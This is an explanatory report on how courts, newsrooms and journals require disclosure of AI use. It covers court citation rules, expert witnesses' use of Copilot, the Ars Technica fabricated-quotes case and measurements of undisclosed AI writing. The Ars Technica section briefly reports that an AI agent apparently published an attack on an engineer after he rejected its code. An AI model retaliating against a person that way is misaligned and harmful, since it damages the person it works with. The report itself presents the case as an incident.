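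The name matters more when a reader wants to know what the model can do, or whether other people could have obtained the same result. De Bie asks authors to disclose any funding from AI companies and any priority access to their models, and a reader can't judge how much that access mattered without knowing which model it was. Alice Barbora Tumpach, a mathematician who works in Vienna, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026), proposing that every mathematics paper list the resources its author had. She notes that she has no professional AI account. In her own AI disclosure, she says that she corrected her English with "a basic LLM", which she doesn't name.

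## What do courts require lawyers, witnesses and experts to declare?

Courts disagree about whether they need to know which AI system someone used or only whether the resulting document is sound. Several recent rules require a person to check the text of lawyers' arguments and take responsibility for it, and some courts also want lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Expert witnesses face the most pressure to explain how they used AI, but even they may not have to name the tool.

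### Checking the citations

On 20 November 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit posted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation by refusing to consider the affected issue, striking the document or ending the appeal. It can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the other side's legal fees.

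Connecticut's state judges require anyone who files a document to verify all the citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and a violation can end the case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Evidence can be much harder to verify than a citation. A lawyer can look up a judgment quickly, but may need a specialist to say whether an AI-sharpened photograph still shows what the camera recorded.

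The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, takes a similar view of lawyers' documents. Its final report of October 2026 makes 15 recommendations, which are not yet rules. *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* (Local Government Lawyer) reports that the council's working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use or identify the tools in documents such as statements of case (a party's written claim or defence). Lawyers would remain responsible for accuracy under their existing professional obligations. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a new practice direction, a document that supplements the court rules, would restate those obligations and the penalties for misusing AI.

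These rules suit legal citations because anyone can check a citation without knowing whether it came from ChatGPT, Claude or a trainee. The reference "[2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin)" identifies one judgment by year, court and number. A reader can search for the judgment to check that it exists, then read it to check that it supports the lawyer's argument.

American judges first addressed AI use through individual standing orders in 2023. Brantley Starr's order in Texas required a human to check any AI-drafted text, while Gabriel Fuentes's in Illinois required lawyers to name the tool and say how they used it.

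### Saying that AI was used

According to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used* (2026), the Superior Court of Cherokee County, Georgia, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to disclose any use of AI to prepare, draft or review a filing, and to certify that their citations are accurate. Because the rule covers review, a lawyer who wrote a brief alone and then asked a chatbot to check the punctuation would apparently have to disclose it.

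The judges were responding to a murder case in nearby Clayton County. Hannah Payne had asked for a new trial, and an assistant district attorney used AI to draft briefs opposing her request and a proposed order for the judge. The state's filings and the trial court's order denying her request cited cases that didn't exist and others that didn't support the arguments. The Georgia Supreme Court discovered the problem during her appeal.

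Anyone in the trial court could have looked up those cases, but the false citations still got into a judge's order. A disclosure on the prosecutor's draft might have prompted someone to check them. Naming the chatbot would have added very little, since no current system is reliable enough to make checking unnecessary. Disclosures will also become less useful as more lawyers use AI, because a judge who sees one on nearly every filing can't use it to decide which filings to check first. A court clerk who looked up every citation would catch more errors than a disclosure rule would, including errors made by people.

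The Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration, patent and other federal cases, has required a declaration of AI use since December 2023. As revised in May 2024, its notice applies to documents prepared for litigation that contain AI-generated content. The declaration goes in the document's first paragraph, and the standard wording states that AI was used to generate content but doesn't include the tool, version or date.

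The revised notice also exempts a lawyer who asks a system to criticise a draft and then makes the changes by hand. This sensibly keeps trivial uses out, but it makes the declaration a poor guide to how much AI contributed. A lawyer has to declare pasting in one routine AI-written paragraph about the history of the case, but may not have to declare reorganising the whole argument on a chatbot's advice.

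### Keeping a witness's own words

The Civil Justice Council wants witnesses of fact, who tell the court what they saw, heard or did, to declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. This is meant to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), the working group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not "the use itself or the tool that produces the result".

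This makes sense for a witness. Suppose a driver writes, "I think the light was red", and asks a chatbot to make her statement clearer. If it returns "The light was red", it has removed her doubt, and the court needs to know that, whichever chatbot she used. If she instead dictates the sentence to a program that transcribes it correctly, the evidence is still hers. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), therefore said that uses like transcription and spell checking need no declaration.

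According to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers worry that the word "influenced" could cover even routine preparation and research. For example, a solicitor might use AI to summarise 3,000 emails, choose 20 of them from the summary and ask the witness about those. The witness might answer entirely in her own words, but AI would have helped decide what she talked about.

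The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed the declaration when the council first proposed it. In Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, the association warned that it would lead to satellite litigation (disputes about the declaration rather than the case), with extra cost and delay. Such disputes are likely because "influenced" is vague. But the consultation also drew concerns that AI tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", and a court can't correct such changes by looking something up.

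Questioning the witness may not establish how AI shaped their statement either. In *M v F*, a 2026 family case that julia507 describes in *AI in the family courts*, the judge was still unclear about this after a lengthy examination. The first draft and the chat would probably have been more informative than the witness's memory, but the council's declaration doesn't require anyone to keep them.

### Explaining an expert's method

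The other side is entitled to challenge the reasoning behind an expert witness's opinions. The council therefore wants a declaration whenever AI has generated or influenced the substance of an expert's report, with enough information for the court and the opposing parties to test the evidence.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the working group, told a conference of expert witnesses in November 2026 that she expected this information might include the method and confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She said it might also include the tool itself, "exceptionally although not always". The phrase is awkward, but it most naturally means that experts will rarely have to name the tool. She also urged experts to start disclosing AI use immediately, without waiting for the new rule.

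The council's three approaches therefore differ as follows:

| Document | Declaration about AI | Is the tool's name required? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's statement of case or written argument | None | No |
| Statement by a witness of fact | AI did not generate or influence the substance | No |
| Expert's report | How AI generated or influenced the substance, if it did | Only exceptionally, on Smith's account |

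*Cornwall Council v M*, decided in 2026, shows why an expert's method matters more than the name of the tool. The case concerned the care of three children whose parents had seriously physically abused two of them. An independent social worker acting as an expert submitted five assessments of the father and relatives who might look after the children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes how her use of Microsoft Copilot came to light.

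Her first assessment didn't mention AI. In the second, in response to questions, she said she had used Copilot in a limited way and not for her professional analysis. She said she had reviewed her reports and took full responsibility for them. But her later reports contained passages that Copilot had evidently addressed to her. One described the new version as "about half the length" and "more likely to withstand cross-examination", and another included praise for the balanced tone of its own wording.

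The judge had no significant objection to her using Copilot to transcribe conversations or correct her grammar. But he found that AI had influenced a significant part of her work and, according to So, he could not give the evidence considerable weight. This mattered a great deal in a case about where children should live, since courts usually give an independent expert's conclusions more weight than those of the council's own social workers.

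The expert had named the tool and accepted responsibility, which is as much as many of the journal policies described earlier require. The court could not tell from either statement how far Copilot had gone beyond grammar. The leftover passages showed this, but they were in the reports only by accident. If she had deleted them before submitting the reports, the judge would have had much less reason to doubt her account.

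The judge also relied on existing family court rules, which require experts to account for any third party's involvement in their report. He explained that this duty could apply to AI as well as to people. An expert who lets a human assistant write the analysis has to say so, and the same could be true of an expert who lets Copilot write it. Courts may therefore be able to demand an explanation before any new rule about AI comes into force.

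### When the expert can't explain the answer

Whittaker's *Garbage in, garbage out* describes a New York dispute in which a beneficiary claimed that a trustee should have sold the trust's property in the Bahamas. Mosby's *How not to use AI in expert evidence* reports that an expert in the case had used Copilot to cross-check calculations. The court's October 2024 decision, *Matter of Weber*, records that he couldn't remember his prompt or explain how Copilot had reached its answer. The judge then asked Copilot a similar question on three court computers and got three slightly different figures.

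Suzuki and Thinking Machines Lab measured this same variation, and here it weakened the expert's evidence. The small differences wouldn't have mattered much if the expert had worked out the damages in a spreadsheet, because the other side could have checked every cell. Without the prompt or the working, the only thing left to examine was whether Copilot was reliable. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that a judge can decide whether to admit it.

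Some experts' mistakes are about sources rather than method. Mosby (2026), in *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*, describes how a US court excluded testimony by an expert on AI and misinformation whose declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist. Anyone could have found that error by searching for the titles. Mosby warns experts not to assume they will spot such mistakes by eye just because they know the subject.

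The Academy of Experts, a British professional body, published guidance in January 2026 that tells experts to consider disclosing their use of AI, according to Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*. Mosby's advice after the New York case was stricter, covering the tool, the prompts and the configuration. With those details, the New York judge could at least have entered the expert's own prompts into Copilot.

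Even those details might not reveal the most serious problem, which is a lawyer supplying an AI-generated draft of the expert's report. One respondent to a 2025 survey of expert witnesses said a solicitor had insisted on doing this. According to the Law Gazette, Mr Justice Waksman, who heads the Technology and Construction Court, called it "a gross breach of duty" and was troubled that 14% of the experts were willing to work on that basis. An expert who signed such a draft after a little editing might truthfully say that she had used no AI herself. To test her independence, the other side would need to know who wrote the first version.

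In August 2025, a committee of the US federal judiciary published a proposed rule that is more general and concerns method, Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. The party would have to meet the existing test for expert testimony by showing that the output rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

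Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials have since been moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules, amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. Defining AI is difficult for any such rule because breath-alcohol meters and language models both produce evidence, but only a language model can give a different answer when the user rephrases the question.

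### Does a signature make the tool's name unnecessary?

The case against naming the tool rests largely on professional responsibility. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for all of it, including what a junior colleague drafted, and the judge can punish that lawyer for a false citation. Courts don't ask which colleague drafted it or which search engine the colleague used. On this view, "I used Claude Opus 5" adds nothing useful and may sound like an excuse.

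This is convincing for legal arguments, because the judge can read the whole argument and reject a bad one without knowing how the lawyer arrived at it.

But a signature is less of a deterrent for people without lawyers. A solicitor who cites an invented case may face a regulator as well as the judge, while someone fighting an eviction alone has no licence to lose. The Civil Justice Council's working group recognised that people without lawyers needed separate treatment. Their use of AI was outside its terms of reference, but the group asked the council and the rule committee to consider guidance urgently. The Tenth Circuit, Connecticut and Cherokee County rules already apply to people without lawyers.

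The argument is much weaker for experts. A judge can't look up whether a particular uncle would be a safe guardian the way she can look up a precedent. The court relies on the expert to observe the family, choose what matters and weigh it. If Copilot did part of that work, the expert's signature shows she agrees with the conclusion, but it doesn't let the father's lawyer find out which observations she left out or whether she had an independent reason for her view. Smith described the main risk as an expert handing over her opinion to an AI agent and losing her independent judgement.

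Describing the method is therefore more useful than naming the tool, but the name can matter too. It matters when the model has a known fault. The image bug in GPT-6 Sol, for example, would be relevant if a radiology expert had used that model to help read an X-ray. The name also matters when the court wants to repeat a calculation or when confidentiality is a concern. The Cornwall judge was reassured partly because Copilot was a closed, secure tool with no risk of publication, and he couldn't have assessed that risk if the expert had said only that she used "AI".

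A rule could require the name in those situations without requiring it in every brief. But an expert left to decide when to name the tool may not know about the fault. OpenAI announced the image bug in a changelog for developers, which few radiologists read. Requiring the tool, version and date in every expert report would be safer, because writing them down takes a minute and the expert can't recover them later without a record.

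### Why lawyers don't want to hand over prompts

Prompts would often show more than any declaration about how someone used AI, but in litigation they can contain material that the law lets people withhold from their opponents. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. American courts also protect "work product", meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a case. A lawyer might ask a chatbot, "Where is our client's story weakest?" If the other side could read that prompt and the answer, it could use them to plan its cross-examination.

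In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors suing OpenAI over the use of their books included some of ChatGPT's answers in their complaint. OpenAI also wanted their other tests, including any that hadn't supported the claim. In August 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that the lawyers' unused prompts were protected, because the choice of questions reflected their thinking about the case. The authors had to provide only the material behind the answers they relied on.

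The ruling protects lawyers' freedom to prepare, but it also lets them show the court only their most striking results. When a party offers ChatGPT's behaviour as evidence, it would be fairer to have an independent expert run a fixed set of prompts and report every result. The lawyers could then keep their own experiments private.

In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, a judge in New York ruled that documents a defendant had made with Claude and later shared with his lawyers weren't privileged, because Claude isn't a lawyer, the provider's terms didn't promise confidentiality, and the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents. People who use an AI system to represent themselves, or to try out arguments before hiring a lawyer, may therefore create a record that the other side can use.

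Prompts can also include confidential information. Those in the Cornwall case could have contained details about abused children, which nobody should publish in an appendix. Smith recommends that experts confirm, when instructed, whether intellectual property, data protection or regulatory obligations prevent them from using AI at all, and that they discuss any intended use with the solicitors first. These concerns are good reasons not to make prompts public, but a judge can order a party to show a document to the court and the other side without publishing it.

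In English civil cases, an expert's report must state the substance of all material instructions from solicitors. Those instructions aren't privileged, but the court normally won't order anyone to produce the documents containing them unless there are reasonable grounds to think the expert's summary is inaccurate or incomplete.

Courts could treat an expert's prompts in the same way. The report would describe what the expert asked the system to do, and the other side could see the transcript if something cast doubt on that description. The passages that Copilot left in the Cornwall reports would easily have raised enough doubt. But the expert would have to keep the transcript from the start, because she couldn't produce a chat she had already deleted.

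## What do newsrooms tell their readers?

A newspaper's readers see only what the newsroom decides to publish about its use of AI, whereas a court can order an expert to hand over a chat. Newsrooms usually put a short label on some AI-assisted items and post a general policy elsewhere on their websites. The policies mostly cover which tasks staff may give to AI and who checks the results, and they rarely help a reader identify the system used for a particular article.

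### When a label appears

The BBC labels AI use wherever audiences might otherwise be misled, according to its *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In news and factual content, it also discloses behind-the-scenes uses that have a significant impact, such as translating an article. In advice to staff on its AI transparency page, the BBC distinguishes direct disclosure, such as a note on an image, from indirect disclosure, such as a line in the credits or in the website's terms and conditions. Staff must disclose directly when they use AI to replace a contributor's face with an invented one to keep the person anonymous. Few readers open the terms and conditions, so most will probably miss disclosures placed there.

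The BBC's labels are meant to explain what the AI did and what a person did. BBC Sport has tried one on AI-assisted live text coverage of English Football League matches. A fan who knows which parts the AI did can decide whether to check a surprising goal against another report. But if the goal is wrong, the fan can't tell from this which model made the mistake.

The Associated Press (AP), which supplies stories to other news outlets, has gradually allowed more uses of AI. Its first standards prohibited staff from using ChatGPT to create publishable content, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that the July 2026 version permits AI for early research, translation, transcription, document summaries, headlines and help with grammar. A journalist must review everything the AI produces.

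AP introduced a labelling rule for translations when it began using AI to turn its English stories into Spanish, because a translation can change a story considerably. America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* adds that Spanish-language staff edit the text before it goes to customers. If the newspaper that reprints the story keeps the label, readers can look for the English original and compare the two, which is more useful than knowing which model translated it.

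The names of some AI tools approved at the New York Times became public through internal documents that the news site Semafor saw. TechSpot reported that the documents listed GitHub Copilot for writing code, Google's Vertex AI for developing products, and Amazon tools for quizzes and social media posts. Journalists could also use AI to tighten paragraphs and suggest edits. But the paper told freelancers, in an email that Harrison Dupré reported for Futurism, not to submit anything that generative AI had "generated, modified or enhanced". A staff article that AI had tightened could therefore appear on the same page as a freelance article whose author wasn't allowed to use AI that way.

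The BBC trains its teams to use Microsoft Copilot, Adobe Firefly and GitHub Copilot, according to the broadcasting trade publication IBC. Lists like these cover a whole organisation, so readers can't tell from them whether a tool was used for a particular report, or which version it was.

### Why newsrooms describe the task

The BBC says it chooses which details to disclose based on what audiences have told it they want to know. Knowing what task AI was used for also helps readers see what could have gone wrong, which most of them couldn't tell from a model's name. If AI translated an article, the meaning may have changed, and if it transcribed an interview, it may have got a word wrong.

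AP's first standards suggest another reason. They treated AI output as unvetted source material, like an anonymous tip. If a chatbot gives a reporter a tip about a company's debts and the reporter confirms it in the company's accounts, the reporter can cite the accounts and has no need to cite the chatbot.

The Columbia Journalism Review reports that most newsrooms with AI policies explicitly ban generative AI for writing and creating images. Interview transcription, grammar suggestions and document review may be more common uses. A ban on AI writing leaves the newsroom with less to label, but false information can still get into an article from a reporter's notes.

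### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the engineer Scott Shambaugh. An AI agent had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article quoted Shambaugh's blog post about the incident, but he pointed out that he had never said the words it attributed to him, Futurism reported.

Two days later Ars Technica replaced the article with an apology from its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) attributes the quotations to "an AI tool" without naming it. Readers could learn from the note that the quotations were false and that the site took responsibility, but not how the quotations had got into the article.

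Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, supplied that part himself on social media. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* quotes his explanation that he had tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code to extract word-for-word passages for his outline. The tool refused to process the post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. According to the rest of his statement, in Aftermath's *Story about AI being mean gets pulled because journalist used AI*, he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He was ill and in a hurry, and didn't check his notes against the original before using them as quotations.

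The error happened because a paraphrase ended up in a list of quotations and nobody compared it with the blog post. The names Claude Code and ChatGPT are the least useful part of this account. Edwards said his co-author, Kyle Orland, had trusted him to provide accurate quotes. If Orland had known the quotes came through a chatbot, he might have checked them, so telling him could have done more good than a label for readers.

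The account also leaves it unclear why the first tool refused. Edwards blamed content restrictions, since the post described harassment. Techdirt pointed instead to Shambaugh's protection of his blog against AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages for AI systems), in which case the tool may never have received the text. The tool's name and date can't establish which explanation is right, but the session's log probably would.

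Ars Technica fired Edwards. Fisher wrote that the site had reviewed its recent work and found no other problems. Outsiders can't easily repeat that review because they have no list of the articles in which reporters used AI. Shambaugh's words were on a public blog, so any reader could check the quotations against them. If he had been interviewed by telephone, probably only he or someone with a recording could have shown that the quotations were false.

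### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted two weeks earlier, explain the rule. Articles behind a paywall count as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read them. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, matters of public interest include politics, justice, public health, consumer safety, and scientific or financial developments open to public debate.

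Publishers don't have to disclose AI-generated text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the review has to be substantive and that the exception no longer applies if AI materially changes the text after an editor approves it. An editor who approves a report on a hospital closure and then lets a chatbot rewrite half of it would have to review it again or label it.

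The exception doesn't cover deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. One of the European Commission's examples is a newspaper podcast that clones the voices of its regular presenters. The newspaper has to disclose the cloning even if an editor checked every word of the script, and people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools.

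Article 50(2) separately requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. Hogan Lovells' *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements* gives 2 December 2026 as the later starting date for this requirement. A newsroom can't use those hidden marks in place of a visible label on a deepfake.

The Commission has also published a code of practice, which organisations can sign to help show that they comply. It includes an optional EU icon in three variants. Signatories commit to having human review policies and ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures to claim the exception for text. Bristows' *The European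 Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that other organisations have to set up human review and designate who is responsible.

In practice, a European newspaper with working editors may publish AI-written articles without telling anyone. Whether a particular article qualifies for the exception depends on what an editor did before publication, which readers cannot see.

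### New York's bill

The New York legislature passed a different rule in June 2026, the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News (FAIR News) Act. It would require a conspicuous label at the top of any news item "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI, or a spoken notice at the start of audio. The text in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) doesn't require the label to include the tool, the version or the date. Content eligible for copyright registration would need no label.

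That exemption could cover a great deal. As the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) points out, work containing AI-generated material can still be eligible for copyright in the United States if it reflects enough human authorship, which officials judge case by case. The European exception depends on who checked the text, while New York's depends on how much of it a person created. The two rules can therefore give different results for the same item:

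| News item | EU rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a report on a council meeting and nobody checks it | Label | Label |
| A chatbot writes the report, and a responsible editor checks every fact but changes little | No label | Probably a label |
| A chatbot makes major changes after the editor's approval | Label, unless an editor reviews it again | Depends on how much human writing remains |
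| A cloned presenter's voice reads a script that a person wrote | Label | Unclear |
| Reporters write an article that includes a chatbot's false quotations | Depends on whether the editing counts as substantive review | Almost certainly no label |

The last row shows how the Ars Technica case would stand if both rules had applied. The most serious error in the table is in an article that would not carry New York's label, because people wrote nearly all of it.

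An earlier version of the bill would have required newsrooms to tell their staff about every AI tool they introduced, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Legislators removed that provision, along with safeguards for sources and a requirement for human oversight. The notification rule might have been more useful than the label for tracing errors, since it would have left each newsroom with a record of which tools it used and when it introduced them.

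Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act. She had not decided by 4 November, when the campaign group NYPIRG urged her to approve it in *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026). On 20 November she vetoed another bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported that she thought it too broad and possibly in conflict with free-speech protections. Opponents of the FAIR News Act make a similar complaint. If Hochul signs the Act, it will take effect 60 days later, with penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each further one.

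### Is an editor's responsibility enough?

Editors can argue that a publisher, like a lawyer who signs a brief, answers for every sentence and has to correct the false ones. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects that New York would force newsrooms to disclose their use of one technology but not others, and so to take a position in a public controversy.

Another objection is practical. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, finds "substantial" too vague to apply to daily work. The R Street Institute, which generally opposes such regulation, expects cautious publishers to label everything or stop using AI. Labeling everything would help readers as little as an AI disclosure on every court filing helps a judge.

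Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, says a newsroom's own policies are a weak guarantee because newsrooms "can change them at will, and they're not enforceable". Ars Technica had a written policy, but it didn't prevent the false quotations. The site's editors accepted responsibility only after the person it had misquoted complained.

Taking responsibility for an article also corrects only that article, while a faulty tool can affect many. Suppose a newspaper used GPT-6 Sol to describe news photographs between 22 and 25 September 2026, when the model had its image bug. A reader who spots one wrong caption can get it corrected, but even the newspaper's editors can find the others only if they kept a list of the captions the model wrote on those days.

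A newsroom could do all this without putting a model identifier at the top of every story. It could label the task for readers and record the tool, version and date for each article in its own publishing system. It would have good reason to keep the prompts private, since they might identify a confidential source. When it corrects an AI-related error, it could name the tool and explain how the mistake happened. Ars Technica could have done this in about two sentences, but readers got that information from the reporter instead.

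## How many people disclose their AI use, and how precisely?

Researchers can't count undisclosed AI use directly, but they can estimate AI use from traces in published text and compare the estimate with how many authors disclose it. The most recent estimate for biomedicine is that 89% of open-access papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing in December 2025. In most counts of journal articles, fewer than 5% disclose any AI use. The two figures measure slightly different things. Disclosure is also far more common when authors are asked for it.

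### Estimating AI use from word frequencies

In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) analysed 1,194,287 biomedical papers published from 2017 to 2025. They tracked 379 words that had become much more common in abstracts by 2024, after chatbots spread. A few of these words are showy, like "delves", but others are plain, like "these" and "potential". They didn't try to decide which individual papers had involved AI.

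The word "these" shows how the method works. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33% of abstracts would have contained it in December 2025. In fact 50% did. AI must have affected at least the extra 17%, but that figure is too low, because some AI-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. To allow for this, the researchers start from the equation

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}} + \beta\,p_{\text{AI}}$$

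Here $q$ is the share of all abstracts that contain the word, $\beta$ is the share that involved AI, and $p_{\text{human}}$ and $p_{\text{AI}}$ are the shares of human-written and AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Solving for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{human}}}$$

Nobody knows $p_{\text{AI}}$, but it can't exceed 1, so the share of AI-assisted abstracts is at least (0.50 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 25%.

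The true share would be exactly 25% only if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", and some don't. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted the papers that contained at least one word from a group. With a large enough group, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one of the words, so $p_{\text{AI}}$ is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written paper contains one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. They chose the group that gave the highest estimate without too much statistical error. In simulations with a known true share, the method's estimate was within 2 percentage points of it.

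The estimated share of papers written with AI help rose from 19% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025. A paper counts if AI helped with any part of it, so one polished paragraph can be enough. Among random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. In 2025, the estimate for whole papers was 85% when the first author worked in South Korea and 28% when the first author worked in the United Kingdom.

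The weakest part of the method is the assumption that human writing would have kept to its old trend. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its vocabulary, which would make the estimate too high. Others now avoid words like "delves" because they sound like a chatbot, which would make it too low. Holzwarth and colleagues expect both effects to be smaller than the effect of AI editing itself, but the assumption becomes less reliable every year. Surveys give the estimate some independent support. In a survey by the publisher Wiley, which Holzwarth and colleagues cite, more than 70% of researchers said in mid-2025 that they used AI to help them write.

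### How many papers disclose it

In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could find, 27 banned AI and 2 allowed it without disclosure. Across 5.2 million papers, AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

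He and Bu could get the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023, and only 76 of them (about 0.1%) disclosed using AI to help with the writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimated that about 40 papers from that quarter showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all the journals that had one (about 70%). The policies therefore don't seem to have prompted many disclosures, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

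The true number of disclosures was probably higher. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but many journals ask for a separate statement just before the references. Some of the policies were also too new to have affected published papers yet.

Later counts are higher, though most are still low. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched engineering articles for statements that an AI tool had worked on the text, and checked each match by hand. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) used an automated search of medRxiv, a medical preprint server. About a fifth of the matches were wrong, but the search missed a similar share of real declarations, so the total should be roughly right. *Lexical Diffusion* covers a single ophthalmology journal. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra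 and Pruthi, 2026) covers two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP, the second of which is on language processing.

| Papers | Counted by | Period | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals in many fields | He and Bu | January to March 2025 | 0.43% |
| Medical preprints | *Em-ergence of the em-dash* | 2025 | 3.6% |
| Engineering articles | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | 2025 | 3.7% |
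| One ophthalmology journal | *Lexical Diffusion* | January 2024 to May 2026 | 4.4% |
| Papers accepted by EMNLP | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 2025 | 40% |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | Mohapatra and Pruthi | 2026 conference | 64% |

Computer scientists were asked more clearly than surgeons to disclose AI use. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on it, and EMNLP's submission checklist had a question about it. Computer scientists may also use AI more than surgeons do and be less embarrassed about it. The engineering disclosures come mostly from one publisher, Elsevier, probably because it asks for a separate declaration.

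Many authors say nobody asked whether they had used AI. The Oxford University Press survey included 1,119 researchers who had published a journal article in the previous year, according to Research Agenda's *AI and the research system* (2026). Of these, 42% said the journal had asked, 40% said it hadn't and 18% weren't sure. The share who said nobody had asked was higher for books (52%) and grant applications (61%).

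### Why the two figures can't be divided

The 89% includes papers in which AI only corrected the English, and many journals don't require authors to disclose that. The share of AI-using authors who hide it may therefore be below the 95% or so implied by comparing 89% with 4%. Suppose that AI helped with 89 papers out of 100 and that 4 included a disclosure. If 60 of the 89 involved only exempt corrections, 29 papers needed a disclosure and 25 lacked one, which would still be a poor record but far better than 85 missing disclosures.

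The figure of 60 is invented, and no one knows the real one. As He and Bu acknowledge, their method can't distinguish a sentence that AI polished from a passage that it wrote. The two percentages also come from different journals and periods.

But exemptions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the Oxford survey, nearly half of journal authors didn't acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). The researchers reported this themselves, so the finding doesn't depend on counting words.

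### Mathematicians in 2026

Disclosure has grown fastest in mathematics. Jin, Ke and Sui (*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, 2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers submitted to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 and found that 3,575 disclosed AI use. The share disclosing AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in the first 20 days of August. The share reporting that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for instance by constructing a proof, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%.

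A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the papers and had to support each answer with a quotation. Volunteers are still checking a sample of its work by hand, so the exact counts may change. The rise may reflect mathematicians using AI more as the models improved or becoming more willing to say so, and the study can't separate the two. The Leiden Declaration, which asks for such disclosures, came out in the middle of the period.

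De Bie read the papers himself. Of the 152 he checked in one week of September, 85 had no AI statement, 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported only other uses such as language editing, and 6 stated that the authors had used no AI. The 61 papers that disclosed some use are 40% of the total, well above the August figure for mathematics as a whole. However, De Bie covered only two fields and included papers that belonged mainly to other fields.

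The 85 papers without a statement are the hardest to interpret. Some of their authors presumably used no AI and others used it without saying so, but a reader can't tell them apart.

### How precise are the disclosures?

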